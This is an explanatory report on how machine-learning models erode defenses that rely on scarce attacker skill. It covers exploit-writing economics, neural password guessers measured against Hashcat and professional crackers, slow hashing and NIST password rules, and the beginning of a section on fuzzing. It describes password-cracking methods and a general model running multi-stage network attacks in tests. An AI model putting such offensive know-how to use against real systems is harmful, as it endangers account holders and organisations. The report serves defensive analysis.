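# How trained models weaken defenses that rely on scarce attacker expertise

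## Attacker expertise and why defenders count on its being scarce

Attacker expertise is the skill, rules of thumb and private tools that people who break into computer systems build up through practice. Anyone can read up on some of it, such as how an operating system lays out a program in memory. Much of it is harder to pass on, such as a sense of which part of a large program probably contains a mistake, knowledge of how people choose passwords, and half-finished code from earlier jobs. A good deal of computer security works only because few people have this expertise. Training can now put part of it into a machine-learning model, and anyone with a copy of the model, or an account with the company that runs it, can then use that part without having learned it.

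A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability, for instance to run the attacker's own program on somebody else's machine. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes further work, because many flaws only crash a program, which is of little use to a thief. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is public, so called because the software's maker has had zero days to deal with it. Once a fix or a description is public, the flaw becomes an n-day and is easier to exploit, since the fix points to the mistake. The patch window is the time between a fix becoming public and a given system installing it.

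Known flaws can stay unpatched for months. Murphy and Stone (2025) describe the case of Equifax, an American credit bureau, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. On March 6, 2017, the Apache project announced a serious flaw in Struts, its software for building web applications. Equifax staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old application. Attackers began exploiting it on May 13, and the company did not notice until the end of July. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans.

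### What a defense can rest on

Some defenses rely on a secret, such as a random 128-bit key. That key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. If guessing is the only way in, an attacker's skill does not shorten the search.

Other defenses rely on computation being expensive. Websites store each password in a scrambled form called a password hash, and a site can use a hash designed to be slow, so that each guess takes processor time and therefore costs the attacker money.

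Many defenses have neither kind of support. These effort-based defenses hold only because attacking them takes scarce skill or time. A hospital that runs old, obscure software may be safe this year only because no capable attacker has spent two weeks studying the software.

Real systems combine these sources of security. When a person makes up a password, the hash determines how much computation each guess takes, and the attacker's knowledge of human habits determines how many guesses are needed. A model that learns those habits reduces the number of guesses but not the computation per guess. That knowledge doesn't help against a password that a machine picked at random.

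### How long the skilled work took

Exploit makers rarely disclose how much work an exploit takes. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study at the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained the records of a private group, which they call BUSBY, that hunts for zero-days and writes exploits for them. The records cover more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Once a BUSBY researcher had found a usable flaw, the median time to a fully working exploit was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. The records did not include how long it took to find the flaws, so Ablon and Bogart asked six other teams, companies and individuals in the trade. Their estimates ranged from two weeks to three months and averaged about one month.

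Those figures allow an estimate of the labor cost. A developer on $150,000 a year costs an employer about $210,000, or roughly $805 per working day. A month of searching plus 22 days of development comes to about 37 working days, or just under $30,000 per exploit. This excludes test equipment and searches that found nothing. Another team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers shipped about four working exploits a year, which is about $52,000 per exploit at the same daily rate. Governments and their suppliers mostly paid between $50,000 and $100,000. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to short supply and the exploit's value to its buyer, though the gap between price and labor cost is considerably smaller under the second estimate.

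Exploit-writing skill was scarce even though books, talks and courses on the subject had been plentiful for years. Ablon and Bogart report that people in the trade compare the work to cooking, where anybody can follow a recipe but it takes a chef to invent a dish from unfamiliar ingredients. Experienced researchers also keep reusable pieces of code, called primitives, that each do one part of an exploit's work and make the next job faster. Even inside BUSBY, the skill was very unevenly spread. Of the 204 exploits that the study lists by researcher, three of the 21 people account for 92, and six people made one each. The skill also has to be maintained, and earlier RAND work estimated that a researcher stays current for about three years without constant effort.

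All of this describes a single group, whose data omit some records for operational reasons. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, called the dataset small and possibly idiosyncratic. The order of magnitude is probably right, since the outside teams also reported weeks of work by people who were scarce.

### When an attack pays

For a criminal, whether to spend those weeks is a question of money. An attack pays when

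p × V > F/n + m

where p is the chance of success against one target, V the value of a target, F the one-time cost of the expertise, n the number of targets and m the cost per target. The left side is the attacker's expected earnings from each target and the right side is the cost of each.

Suppose p = 0.1 and V = $2,000, so the attacker can expect $200 per target, and m = $1. Suppose also that F is first $100,000, the top of the usual price range in the RAND study, and then $1,000.

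| One-time cost F | Targets n | Cost per target (F/n + m) | Pays at $200 expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | $10,001 | No |
| $100,000 | 100,000 | $2 | Yes |
| $1,000 | 10 | $101 | Yes |
| $1,000 | 100,000 | $1.01 | Yes |

Cheaper expertise saves the mass attacker only 99 cents per target, but it saves the attacker with ten targets $9,900 per target, enough to make an unprofitable attack profitable. Solving the inequality for n shows that an attack needs at least F/(pV − m) targets to be profitable, which is 503 at the higher price and 6 at the lower. A fall in F therefore matters most for attacks tailored to few targets, such as attacks on a program with a few hundred users, an unusual configuration, or a single company.

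An attack can also require expertise for each target, which raises m, the cost per target. Suppose each target takes a day of a skilled person's time, at the $805 a day that follows from Ablon and Bogart's figures. The attack then loses money at any scale, even if the fixed cost F falls to zero, because each target returns less than $805. If a model does that day's work for $20, attacking ten targets with F = $1,000 costs $120 per target, and the attack is profitable.

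### Why most possible attacks never happen

The inequality also explains why most people leave several weak links in their security and come to no harm, which puzzled security researchers because textbooks treat a defense as a chain that fails at its weakest link. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that an attacker who targets people in bulk has to make a profit on average across everyone attacked. In their example, learning the name of one person's dog is easy and may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

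Herley (2016) develops this argument in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets hardly raises the total cost, as with spam, and non-scalable if cost grows in proportion. In the terms used above, the total cost is F + mn, and an attack scales as long as F makes up most of it. Attacks that take effort for each victim do not scale, and most conceivable attacks are of this kind. Attackers are also few. Herley points out that even if there were two million of them, users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

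The difficulty of finding the right victims also lowers p. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites mammography, where decades of work and millions of examples have produced a test that is positive about 14 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. An attacker with a poor test must either waste effort on unprofitable targets or skip most of the profitable ones. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), concluded that targeted attacks need value to be both visible and concentrated among a few victims.

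A thief who gets into an account must also get the money out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on, and Herley argues that the supply of accomplices limits the trade more than the supply of stolen passwords does. A criminal who sold access to hijacked home computers in rich countries got $100 to $180 per thousand machines, or 10 to 18 cents each. At that V, an attacker cannot afford an m of even one dollar.

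Many poorly defended organizations also get by because there are far more of them than there are people able to attack them. Murphy and Stone call firms with old software, thin security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations", and cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Well-paid software jobs draw away some potential attackers, and the risk of arrest deters some of the rest. Murphy and Stone think such firms have not been foolish to spend little on security, since they were seldom attacked. They worry that the firms' estimate of the risk will go out of date when attackers' labor gets cheap.

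### What cheaper expertise changes, and what it leaves alone

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same model of attacker profit: profit per victim times number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. They observe that attackers can tailor an attack to one rich target or run a generic one against millions, but can almost never do both. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers ignore the small program. They expect language models to change this by making it worthwhile to attack rarely used software and to tailor what happens after a break-in to each victim. The models can be less reliable than a hospital would require, because if a tenth of their attempts rest on flaws that do not exist, the attacker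 loses only a tenth of the proceeds.

They also think tailoring could raise V, because a criminal who understood everything on a victim's machine could demand a larger ransom. The evidence for this is mixed. The specialists who gave estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) largely agreed that a ransom depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, and hardly at all on the attacker's skill beyond an adequate level. But they were judging attacks on firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, where criminals already study the victim's ability to pay. The case for a higher V is stronger for private individuals, whom nobody has had time to study. For firms, it is safer to hold V fixed and expect the change in F and m.

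The model leaves out attackers who do not want money. A spy service that wants one ministry's files will pay any plausible F for that single target. Carlini and colleagues exclude such states, reasoning that they already have the resources they need. Scarce expertise protected ordinary people and small firms from criminals, but it never did much to protect a ministry from spies.

### Two ways a model can hold expertise

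A specialized model is trained for a single attack task on data about that task. The clearest example is a network that learns the patterns in leaked passwords and produces likely guesses. Such a model needs a large number of examples. Hundreds of millions of passwords have leaked, but there are far fewer working exploits for unknown flaws to train on, because their owners keep them private.

General-purpose models are large language models trained on broad data, and they can pick up security skills as a by-product. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) presents Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that turned out to be strikingly good at security tasks. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," the company wrote, as quoted by Claw Times, and it credited general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders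 cannot inspect the training, and "explicitly" leaves room for training that encouraged these skills indirectly. Still, the account fits Murphy and Stone's point that companies have strong commercial reasons to build models that write and understand code, and that the same ability can be used to find and exploit flaws. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models of two years earlier could barely manage beginner-level security tasks, while Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests.

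The two routes differ in who pays for training. Someone has to pay to gather data and train a specialized model, but after that copies are nearly free and nobody can recall them. The developer of a general-purpose model has already paid to train it for other reasons, so the attacker's F shrinks to the price of access and some supervision. The developer can watch for misuse and refuse requests while the model runs on its own computers, but loses that control if it publishes the model for download.

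General-purpose models also affect the other term of the inequality, m, when they work as agents, using tools and taking many steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents will lower m, the marginal cost of a customized attack. Defenders can buy the same agents. The offense-defense balance is how much attackers gain, compared with defenders, from the same spending or technology, and it depends in part on how often both sides find the same bugs. It also depends on whether defenders act on what they find. Two years before the Equifax break-in, an audit listed eight deficiencies in how the company handled patches, and the company did not make the recommended repairs.

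## Password guessing: neural networks and hand-written rules

Password guessing gives a specialized model more to learn from than most other attacks do, because each leaked password shows how someone made up a secret they could remember. Professional password crackers studied these leaks by hand for years before researchers trained large neural networks on them, so it should be possible to measure how much of the professionals' skill a network learns.

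### How offline guessing works

An attacker who types guesses into a login page gets few attempts, because most sites block or slow an account after repeated failures. Offline guessing begins once the attacker has copied the site's database of password hashes. A hash function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so the attacker picks a likely password, hashes it as the site would, and looks for the result in the stolen list. A match reveals the password, which may also open the user's accounts elsewhere, since people reuse passwords.

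How many guesses an attacker can make depends mostly on the hash. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) used a machine with six graphics cards to make about 10 billion guesses per second against NTLM, the fast hash that Windows uses. Slow hashes can cut that rate by a factor of thousands or millions. Some, such as bcrypt, repeat their calculation many times, and others use a lot of memory. Careful sites also mix a random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, so two people with the same password have different hashes and the attacker has to repeat the search for each.

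At 10 billion guesses per second, trying all of the roughly 6 × 10^19 possible ten-character passwords would take about 190 years, so attackers try likely passwords first. They usually start with a word list of dictionary words and previously leaked passwords, then apply mangling rules to it. One rule adds two digits, so that "letmein" becomes "letmein99". Another capitalizes the first letter, and another replaces every e with a 3. Two free programs, Hashcat and John the Ripper, apply such rules very quickly and come with ready-made sets of them.

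Anyone can download those rule sets, so the scarce skill is knowing which rules to use with which words, and in what order. In *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength* (2020), Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues applied one small set of rules to four word lists drawn from the same leak: all-digit passwords, all-capital ones, five-character ones and ten-character ones. Rules that guessed many passwords with one list did very badly with the others, which makes the skill hard to learn from a handbook. Professionals have to tune their rules and word lists together by trying them on real databases. KoreLogic, a security firm that recovers passwords for large companies, had been refining its private lists and rules for ten years when Ur and colleagues hired it in 2015.

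### Professionals against automated methods

The researchers needed passwords that KoreLogic's analysts had never seen, so they could not use the well-known leaks. Instead, they used passwords that paid participants had made up for earlier experiments. Passwords in the first set had to have at least eight characters, including lowercase letters, capitals, digits and symbols. Those in the second set had to have 16 characters of any kind, and those in the third had to have 12 characters of at least three kinds.

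They compared the analysts with four automated methods: Hashcat, John the Ripper, a Markov model and a probabilistic context-free grammar. The Markov model predicts each character from the five before it. The grammar learns templates such as "six letters, then two digits" and fills them with common strings. Both already learned from leaked passwords, but by counting, without a neural network.

The analysts beat all of these methods. Within 10^14 guesses, they recovered 44 percent of the complex eight-character passwords and 33 percent of each of the two longer sets. Hashcat, the best single method at high guess counts, recovered about 30 percent of the complex set and just over 20 percent of the 16-character set. On the 12-character passwords, however, all four automated methods did better than the analysts until more than 10^13 guesses had been made. The analysts pulled ahead only after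 one of them had studied the passwords cracked so far and written new rules to fit them.

The gap nearly closed when Ur and colleagues combined the four automated methods and counted a password as guessed if any of them had reached it. By that measure, the automated methods had guessed more than 40 percent of the complex set after 10^13 guesses, and the professionals were never far ahead up to that point. A real attacker running all four methods would need up to four times as many guesses, which is a small increase when the guesses run into the trillions.

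Getting the automated methods to work that well also took expertise. With its default rules, Hashcat guessed about 2 percent of the complex passwords before it ran out of guesses. The 30 percent came from a larger set of rules that a password researcher at another security company had lent to the study. The collection of public methods that nearly matched the professionals therefore already contained a good deal of expert work.

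Ur and colleagues also ran four trials on another 4,239 passwords to find out which of the professionals' tools mattered most. Making KoreLogic use public rules hurt its results far more than making it use the researchers' word list. Letting an analyst write new rules late in the attack also improved results greatly. The professionals' main advantages were therefore their private rules and their ability to add to them during an attack, both of which come from practice.

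### Networks that learn to guess

Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, were the first to make a neural network work well at this task. Their network reads the beginning of a password and gives a probability for every possible next character, including a marker for the end. The probability of a whole password is the product of these steps. For the password "bad" it is

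P(b) × P(a after b) × P(d after ba) × P(end after bad)

An attacker can use the network's estimates of how likely people are to choose each password and try the most likely ones first. Nobody has to write a rule such as "people put digits at the end", because the network learns such patterns from examples.

The network guessed 70 percent of the complex eight-character passwords within 10^15 guesses, compared with 57 percent for the next best method. It generally pulled ahead of the other methods after about 10^10 guesses, and it did particularly well on long or complex passwords, for which there was least training data. The researchers estimated these figures by sampling, since their software would have needed roughly 16 days to write out 10 billion guesses. A combination of all the methods still beat the network alone, so the older methods captured patterns that it had not learned. More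 training data did not always help. The network did worse on a leak from the web host 000webhost after training on 105 million passwords than after training on 33 million.

The network was also small. The full version needed 60 megabytes, compared with 4.7 gigabytes for the grammar and 1.1 gigabytes for the Markov model. A reduced version with about 683,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) compressed to 640 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs, and was only slightly worse at guessing ordinary passwords. KoreLogic's rules were useful only to KoreLogic, but anyone can copy a file of this size, and Melicher and colleagues released their software for others to use.

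The next model to draw attention, PassGAN, was weaker. Briland Hitaj and colleagues presented it in 2017. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates passwords, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Weir (2017), who had introduced the grammar method eight years earlier, called PassGAN's results very poor in a post to john-users, the mailing list for users of John the Ripper. Its developers had shown that adding its guesses to a standard Hashcat attack cracked more passwords than the attack alone, but almost any second method does that, and they had not tried the alternatives. PassGAN's code was not public, so Weir couldn't compare it directly with the 2016 network. From the published figures, he judged the 2016 network much more effective and recommended it to anyone who wanted to guess passwords with neural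 networks.

### Learning which rule suits which word

All these networks generate whole passwords without using the rules that professionals rely on. Pasquini and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a rule suits a word, which is part of the analyst's job. For example, people often add digits to a name, and they are more likely to repeat a short word than a long one. An ordinary attack ignores such habits and applies every rule to every word.

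To build the training data, the researchers took the passwords leaked from LinkedIn as a word list, applied each rule to each word, and recorded whether the result appeared in a collection of about 400 million other leaked passwords. More than 95 percent did not. The network learned from these records to estimate the probability that a given rule turns a given word into a password somebody uses. A single pass through the network scores every rule for a word, and the attack then skips the rules that score below a threshold.

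At a moderate threshold, the network kept only 10 to 15 percent of the rules for each word, and the attack recovered almost as many passwords as before. Roughly 90 percent of the guesses in the ordinary attack had therefore contributed little. Scoring the rules added little to the running time.

This is the clearest case in the password literature of a model taking over a judgment that experts make. However, the network only chooses among rules that people or simple programs have already written. It cannot write new ones, as KoreLogic did to make its late jump in 2015. Pasquini and colleagues also measured the saving in guesses on rule sets that come with Hashcat. A professional who has spent ten years matching rules to words presumably already wastes fewer guesses and would gain less.

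The paper's most striking result comes from a separate technique that involves no learning. Whenever the attack guesses a password correctly, it adds that password to the word list and applies the rules to it as well. If a site's users often put the site's name in their passwords, for example, each one found can lead to others. In an attack on passwords leaked from the video service Animoto, this technique raised the share recovered from about 15 percent to about 80 percent.

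That attack had started from a poor word list, the 184,000 passwords of a small software forum. An attack using 36 million passwords from the family-history site MyHeritage recovered more than 80 percent of the same target without any feedback. The technique made up for a poor word list but added much less to a good one. Pasquini and colleagues think professionals probably used it already. Even so, it helps novices more than experts, because novices start with poor lists.

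### Ten years of models, measured together

Most studies of learned guessers use their own data and way of counting, which makes it hard to tell whether the field has advanced. In *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) rebuilt six of the models and tested them under the same conditions on eight leaks, which took more than 15,000 hours of computing. The standard test in the field is the 2009 leak from RockYou, a games company. After 500 million guesses, the 2016 network had matched 60.5 percent of RockYou's test passwords. PassGPT, a 2023 model with the design of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 but trained only on passwords, had matched 48.9 percent. PassGAN had matched 12.4 percent, which supports Weir's opinion of it. Across all eight leaks, the 2016 network averaged 49 percent and PassGPT 37 percent.

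The 2016 design needed surprisingly little data, still matching 56 percent of passwords when trained on one million RockYou passwords instead of ten million. It did worse on passwords from a different site, guessing 18.7 percent of those from the Chinese shopping site Taobao when trained on RockYou, compared with 45.5 percent when trained on Taobao's own users. It also did much worse on longer passwords, matching 73 percent of those with four to seven characters and under 12 percent of those with 11 or 12.

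Hashcat did better than its reputation among machine-learning researchers would suggest. On the two smallest leaks, from the dating site Ashley Madison and the Italian mail provider Libero, it beat every neural model except the 2016 network. It fell behind on the larger leaks, which Corrias and colleagues attribute partly to their own set-up. Hashcat applies all of its rules to one word before moving on to the next, and they kept only the first 500 million guesses, though a real attacker would keep going. With 10,000 rules, for example, Hashcat would reach that limit after only 50,000 words, however long the list.

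The newest result suggests a cheaper way to make such a model. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) took the published GPT-2, which had already learned English from web pages, and trained it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords. This took 30 hours on one consumer graphics card. A card of that class draws about 150 watts, so the electricity cost roughly a dollar. With 100,000 guesses, their model guessed 0.085 percent of the test passwords and Hashcat guessed 0.092 percent. With 10 million guesses, their model reached 5.66 percent and Hashcat 4.65 percent. With 100 million, their model reached 22.5 percent and PassGPT 19.4 percent, but Anand and colleagues give no figure for Hashcat.

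They believe the gain over PassGPT came from GPT-2's knowledge of language. That is plausible but unproven, because their model was also larger and trained for three passes over the data instead of one, and they did not test these changes separately. Melicher and colleagues had found that adding dictionary words to the training data made their network worse. Both findings can be true, because a model that learns English before passwords doesn't have to treat them as one kind of text. On newer passwords, from a 2020 leak, the GPT-2 model matched 17.7 percent after 100 million guesses, about four fifths of its RockYou score.

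Its lead over Hashcat is less impressive than it looks because Anand and colleagues ran Hashcat with the default rules. In a 2015 comparison, those rules reached only 2 percent, while a better set reached 30 percent.

### Why the percentages cannot go in one league table

PassGPT scores 48.9 percent on RockYou in Corrias and colleagues' 2025 study and 19.4 percent in Anand and colleagues' 2026 study because the two tested it differently. Corrias and colleagues allowed five times as many guesses. They also removed passwords that appeared in both the training and test data from the training data, while Anand and colleagues removed them from the test data. Removing them from the training data leaves more of the common, easily guessed passwords in the test. PassGPT+'s 22.5 percent and the 2016 network's 60.5 percent also come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

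| Study | Passwords under attack | Guesses | Rule-based opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ur and colleagues | Made up for research, 8 to 16 or more characters | Up to 10^14 | Professionals with private rules; tuned Hashcat and John the Ripper |
| Melicher and colleagues | The same kind, plus one leak | Estimated up to 10^25 | Public rule sets |
| Corrias and colleagues | Eight leaks, up to 12 characters | 5 × 10^8 | One ready-made rule set for each tool |
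| Anand and colleagues | Two leaks, up to 10 characters | Up to 10^8 | Hashcat's default rules, up to 10^7 guesses |

The guess counts matter most, because the recent benchmarks end while Hashcat is still at its weakest. The six-card machine of 2015 would have made 500 million guesses against a fast hash in a twentieth of a second. In the 2015 study, Hashcat had guessed under 3 percent of the complex passwords after a billion guesses and about 30 percent after more than ten trillion.

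A count of guesses also leaves out the time it takes to produce them. If a method needs N guesses, spends g seconds producing each one and h seconds hashing it, the attack takes

N × (g + h)

seconds. Hashcat's g is close to zero. The 2016 network's g, from the 16 days that 10 billion guesses would have taken, was about 0.00014 seconds. Against a fast hash, Hashcat could therefore make over a million guesses in the time the network made one. Suppose the network needed only a tenth as many guesses. It would then be the quicker method only if h were more than g/9, which means a hash slow enough to hold the attacker to about 65,000 guesses per second. Newer cards and better software have certainly raised that threshold, but a network still has to do millions of multiplications for every character. Learned guessers are thus mainly a threat to sites with slow hashes, where each guess costs enough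 that choosing it well is worth the trouble. Against fast hashes, cheap bad guesses usually win.

### The missing test against private rules

No later study repeated the 2015 comparison. From 2016 to 2026, researchers measured their models against publicly available rule sets, so it remains unknown whether a modern network would beat KoreLogic's private rules, or how much KoreLogic's analysts would gain by using one. Combined automated methods were already close to the professionals in 2015, and the 2016 network improved on each of those methods. A good network together with a good rule set therefore probably matches a professional's opening attack today, but probably does not match an analyst who keeps writing new rules as passwords are cracked.

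The nearest thing to a current test is Crack Me If You Can, a contest that KoreLogic has run since 2010, mostly at the DEF CON hacker convention. Teams get a set of hashes and a limited time to recover as many passwords as they can. The skill is concentrated in a few teams. According to KoreLogic's list of past winners, four teams account for all 15 wins in the professional division between 2010 and 2024, and hashcat took ten of them. RAND's records of exploit writers showed a similar pattern, with a few people writing most of the exploits.

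KoreLogic's password-cracking contest skipped DEF CON in 2025 and returned in August 2026, after general-purpose models had become far more capable. Its result does not show how much trained models helped. Teams could use as many machines as they liked and any software that was public or that they had written themselves, including neural networks and private rules (KoreLogic, 2026). KoreLogic scored teams on the number of hashes they cracked, weighted by hash type, so a high score could come from a better model, better rules, more graphics cards or more people working overnight. In its instructions for entrants, *howto register* (2026), KoreLogic asks winning professional teams to write up their methods afterwards. Those accounts could show whether the best crackers now rely on trained models, but a proper test would have to give one team the same hardware and rules twice, once with the model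 and once without.

### The defender's arithmetic

Guessing effort is easiest to compare in bits. If an attacker needs 2^b guesses to reach a password, the password has b bits of strength against that attacker, and each extra bit doubles the work. A model that reaches the password in a tenth of the guesses removes log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. The largest saving that Pasquini and colleagues measured was roughly this size.

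The site can add those bits back by using a slower hash. The attacker's total computing time is the number of guesses N times the time c needed to test each one. If a model cuts N by a factor of ten and the new hash takes ten times as long to compute, the total is (N/10) × 10c = Nc, the same as before. The table shows this calculation for passwords that an ordinary rule-based attack would reach after the number of guesses in the first column. It assumes 10 billion guesses per second for the fast hash and, for illustration, 10,000 per second for the slow one.

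| Guesses needed with ordinary rules | Fast hash | Slow hash | Slow hash, model needs a tenth of the guesses | Same model, hash ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.01 seconds | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10^10 | 1 second | 12 days | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10^12 | 100 seconds | 3.2 years | 116 days | 3.2 years |

The slow hash matters far more than the model. Moving from the fast hash to the slow one multiplies the attacker's time by a million, or about 20 bits, while the model cuts it about tenfold, or 3.3 bits. The 2024 contest shows the same pattern. According to KoreLogic's *password info*, the professional division recovered 83 percent of the fast NTLM hashes but 31 percent of those made with SM3crypt, a slow hash that some Linux systems use. The casual division recovered 38 percent and 0.4 percent, respectively. The passwords behind the two kinds of hash may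 have differed in difficulty, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

A slower hash also raises the site's costs, since the site has to compute the hash at every login. A site with a million logins a day and a hash that takes a tenth of a second uses about 28 processor-hours a day on logins. A hash ten times slower would raise that to 278. At five cents per processor-hour, the daily bill would go from $1.40 to $14. Most sites could afford that, although users would notice logins that took a full second.

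The main weakness of this defense is that a site can't apply a slower hash to copies of its database that have already been stolen. Anyone who still holds a database stolen in 2016 can attack its 2016 hashes with the models and faster hardware of 2026. The security company Hive Systems (2026) reports that the time needed to crack a password falls by roughly 20 to 25 percent a year, and does not think hardware built for AI is behind the trend. At that rate, hardware takes about a decade to give attackers a tenfold gain, so a model that provides the same gain is equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

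The 3.3 bits are also an average, and the attacker's choice of method can matter much more for individual passwords. In the 2015 study, John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st attempt at the complex passwords, while the grammar never guessed it. A slower hash wouldn't protect a password that can be guessed in 801 attempts.

Neither neural networks nor hand-written rules help guess a password that a machine picks at random, because every string is equally likely. There are 62^12, or about 3 × 10^21, possible passwords of twelve upper- and lowercase letters and digits. The machine that tested 10 billion guesses per second would need about 10,000 years to try them all. Shorter random passwords are weaker only because there are fewer of them. The same machine could try every eight-character password made from the 95 keyboard characters in under eight days if the site used a fast hash.

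A password's randomness has to come from a random number generator, not a chatbot. For the 2024 contest, KoreLogic (2024) asked a language model for security advice and used the passwords it suggested, such as "Hal9000HatesYou". The two divisions recovered 14 and 7 percent of these passwords, compared with 63 and 39 percent of the common leaked passwords in the same contest. The teams would not have recovered randomly generated strings of the same length.

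### Strength meters and the current rules

The best defensive use of a guessing model is to run it before an attacker does. When a user chooses a password, a strength meter can estimate how many guesses an attacker would need and warn the user if the number is low. Most website meters used to count characters and symbols, so they would rate "P@ssw0rd!" as strong. Running a full guessing attack gives a much better estimate but takes hours or days, and sending the password to a server for checking exposes it to new risks.

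This is why Melicher and colleagues wanted a network small enough to fit in a web page. It runs in the user's browser, so the password never leaves the machine, and it takes about 17 milliseconds to update its estimate after each character. They compared it with two other meters on 3,062 ordinary passwords and counted the unsafe errors, where a meter rated a password as harder to guess than it was. Yahoo's meter made 984, zxcvbn, which Dropbox developed from carefully hand-written heuristics, made 270, and the network made 164. Among the 10,000 likeliest passwords, where an error does the most harm, zxcvbn made 84 unsafe errors and the network made 11. The researchers measured all three meters against the combined automated methods, which the 2015 study had found to be a fair substitute for a professional.

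The same file can therefore serve an attacker or a defender. The defender needs to run it only once for each new password, and a warning can lead someone to choose a password that takes billions more guesses to crack. But a password meter doesn't protect passwords that people chose years ago, and people can ignore its warnings.

Sites can restrict which passwords users choose. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules that US federal systems follow and many companies copy. The fourth revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines, published in 2025, requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only thing protecting an account, and at least eight when the user must also present a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Sites must reject any new password that appears on a list of common and previously leaked ones. They must store passwords with a salt and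 a suitable hashing scheme, and NIST recommends making each hash take as much computation as the site can handle. Sites must also let people use password managers, which generate and store random passwords.

The guidelines no longer let sites demand a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols, or make people change their passwords on a schedule without evidence of a breach. One reading of the evidence conflicts with the first ban. Corrias and colleagues found that the two leaks hardest to guess came from sites with stricter rules, and concluded that even modest rules help. But people meet such demands in predictable ways. Nearly half of the passwords in the eight leaks ended in a digit, the sort of habit a model learns first.

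The 2015 results support NIST's emphasis on length, provided that sites also refuse common passwords. With 10^14 guesses, the professionals recovered 44 percent of the complex eight-character passwords and 33 percent of the 16-character ones that had no other requirement. The long passwords did worse only in the first billion guesses, because some people had chosen strings like "1234567890123456", which a list of common passwords would block. Nobody has repeated the test with today's models. Passwords chosen by a password manager are at little risk from professionals or models, and a hardware authenticator proves who the user is without a password.

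## Fuzzing: learned input generation and machine-written harnesses

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Like password cracking, it combines cheap computation with human judgment about what to try. Fuzzing programs, called fuzzers, are free to download, so the judgment has always been the scarce part. Researchers first tried to train small, purpose-built neural networks to supply that judgment, with little lasting success. General-purpose language models have since taken over much of this work.

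### How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

The simplest fuzzer feeds a program random bytes, and most programs reject them at the first check. If a file must start with a specific four-byte marker, random bytes will match it about once in 2^32, or 4.3 billion, tries, which takes about 50 days at a thousand runs per second.

Coverage-guided fuzzers do better by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. The user supplies some starting inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer randomly changes a few bytes of a seed, runs the program on the result, and records which edges (jumps from one block of code to another) the run used. If the run used an edge that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the new input and changes it further; otherwise it discards it. If the program checks its marker one byte at a time, each correct byte opens a new edge, so the fuzzer can keep that byte while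 it works on the next. It then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in all, provided it changes the right bytes.

Fuzzers use coverage as a proxy for finding bugs. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) defines the real goal as a function F(x) that equals 1 if input x triggers a bug and 0 if it does not. F is 0 for almost all inputs, so it can't guide the search, whereas fuzzers find new edges often enough to use them as a guide. But a fuzzer can run a flawed line thousands of times without supplying the values that make it fail.

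### What people had to supply

Someone had to choose the seeds, the example inputs a fuzzer starts from, because with poor ones it may never get past the early checks. For complicated file formats, someone also had to write a grammar, a description of valid files that the fuzzer can use to make new ones. The PDF specification, for example, is more than 1,300 pages long. According to *Learn&Fuzz* (Godefroid, Peleg and Singh, 2017), writing grammars by hand was slow and error-prone but was also the most effective way to fuzz such formats.

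A library needs a harness as well, because it is code that other programs call and does nothing when run by itself. The harness is a small program that converts the fuzzer's bytes into input the library accepts and calls the library's functions. The fuzzer can test only what the harness calls. Whoever writes the harness has to know which functions are worth testing, what must happen before each call, and whether the harness or the library must free the memory afterwards.

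Somebody then has to sort the crashes, because one bug can produce hundreds of them and some come from mistakes in the harness rather than flaws in the library. Google (2024) describes the whole job as drafting a harness, fixing it until it compiles, running it briefly to catch obvious mistakes, running it for longer and tracing the cause of each crash, and finally fixing the flaws.

### Learning the format from examples

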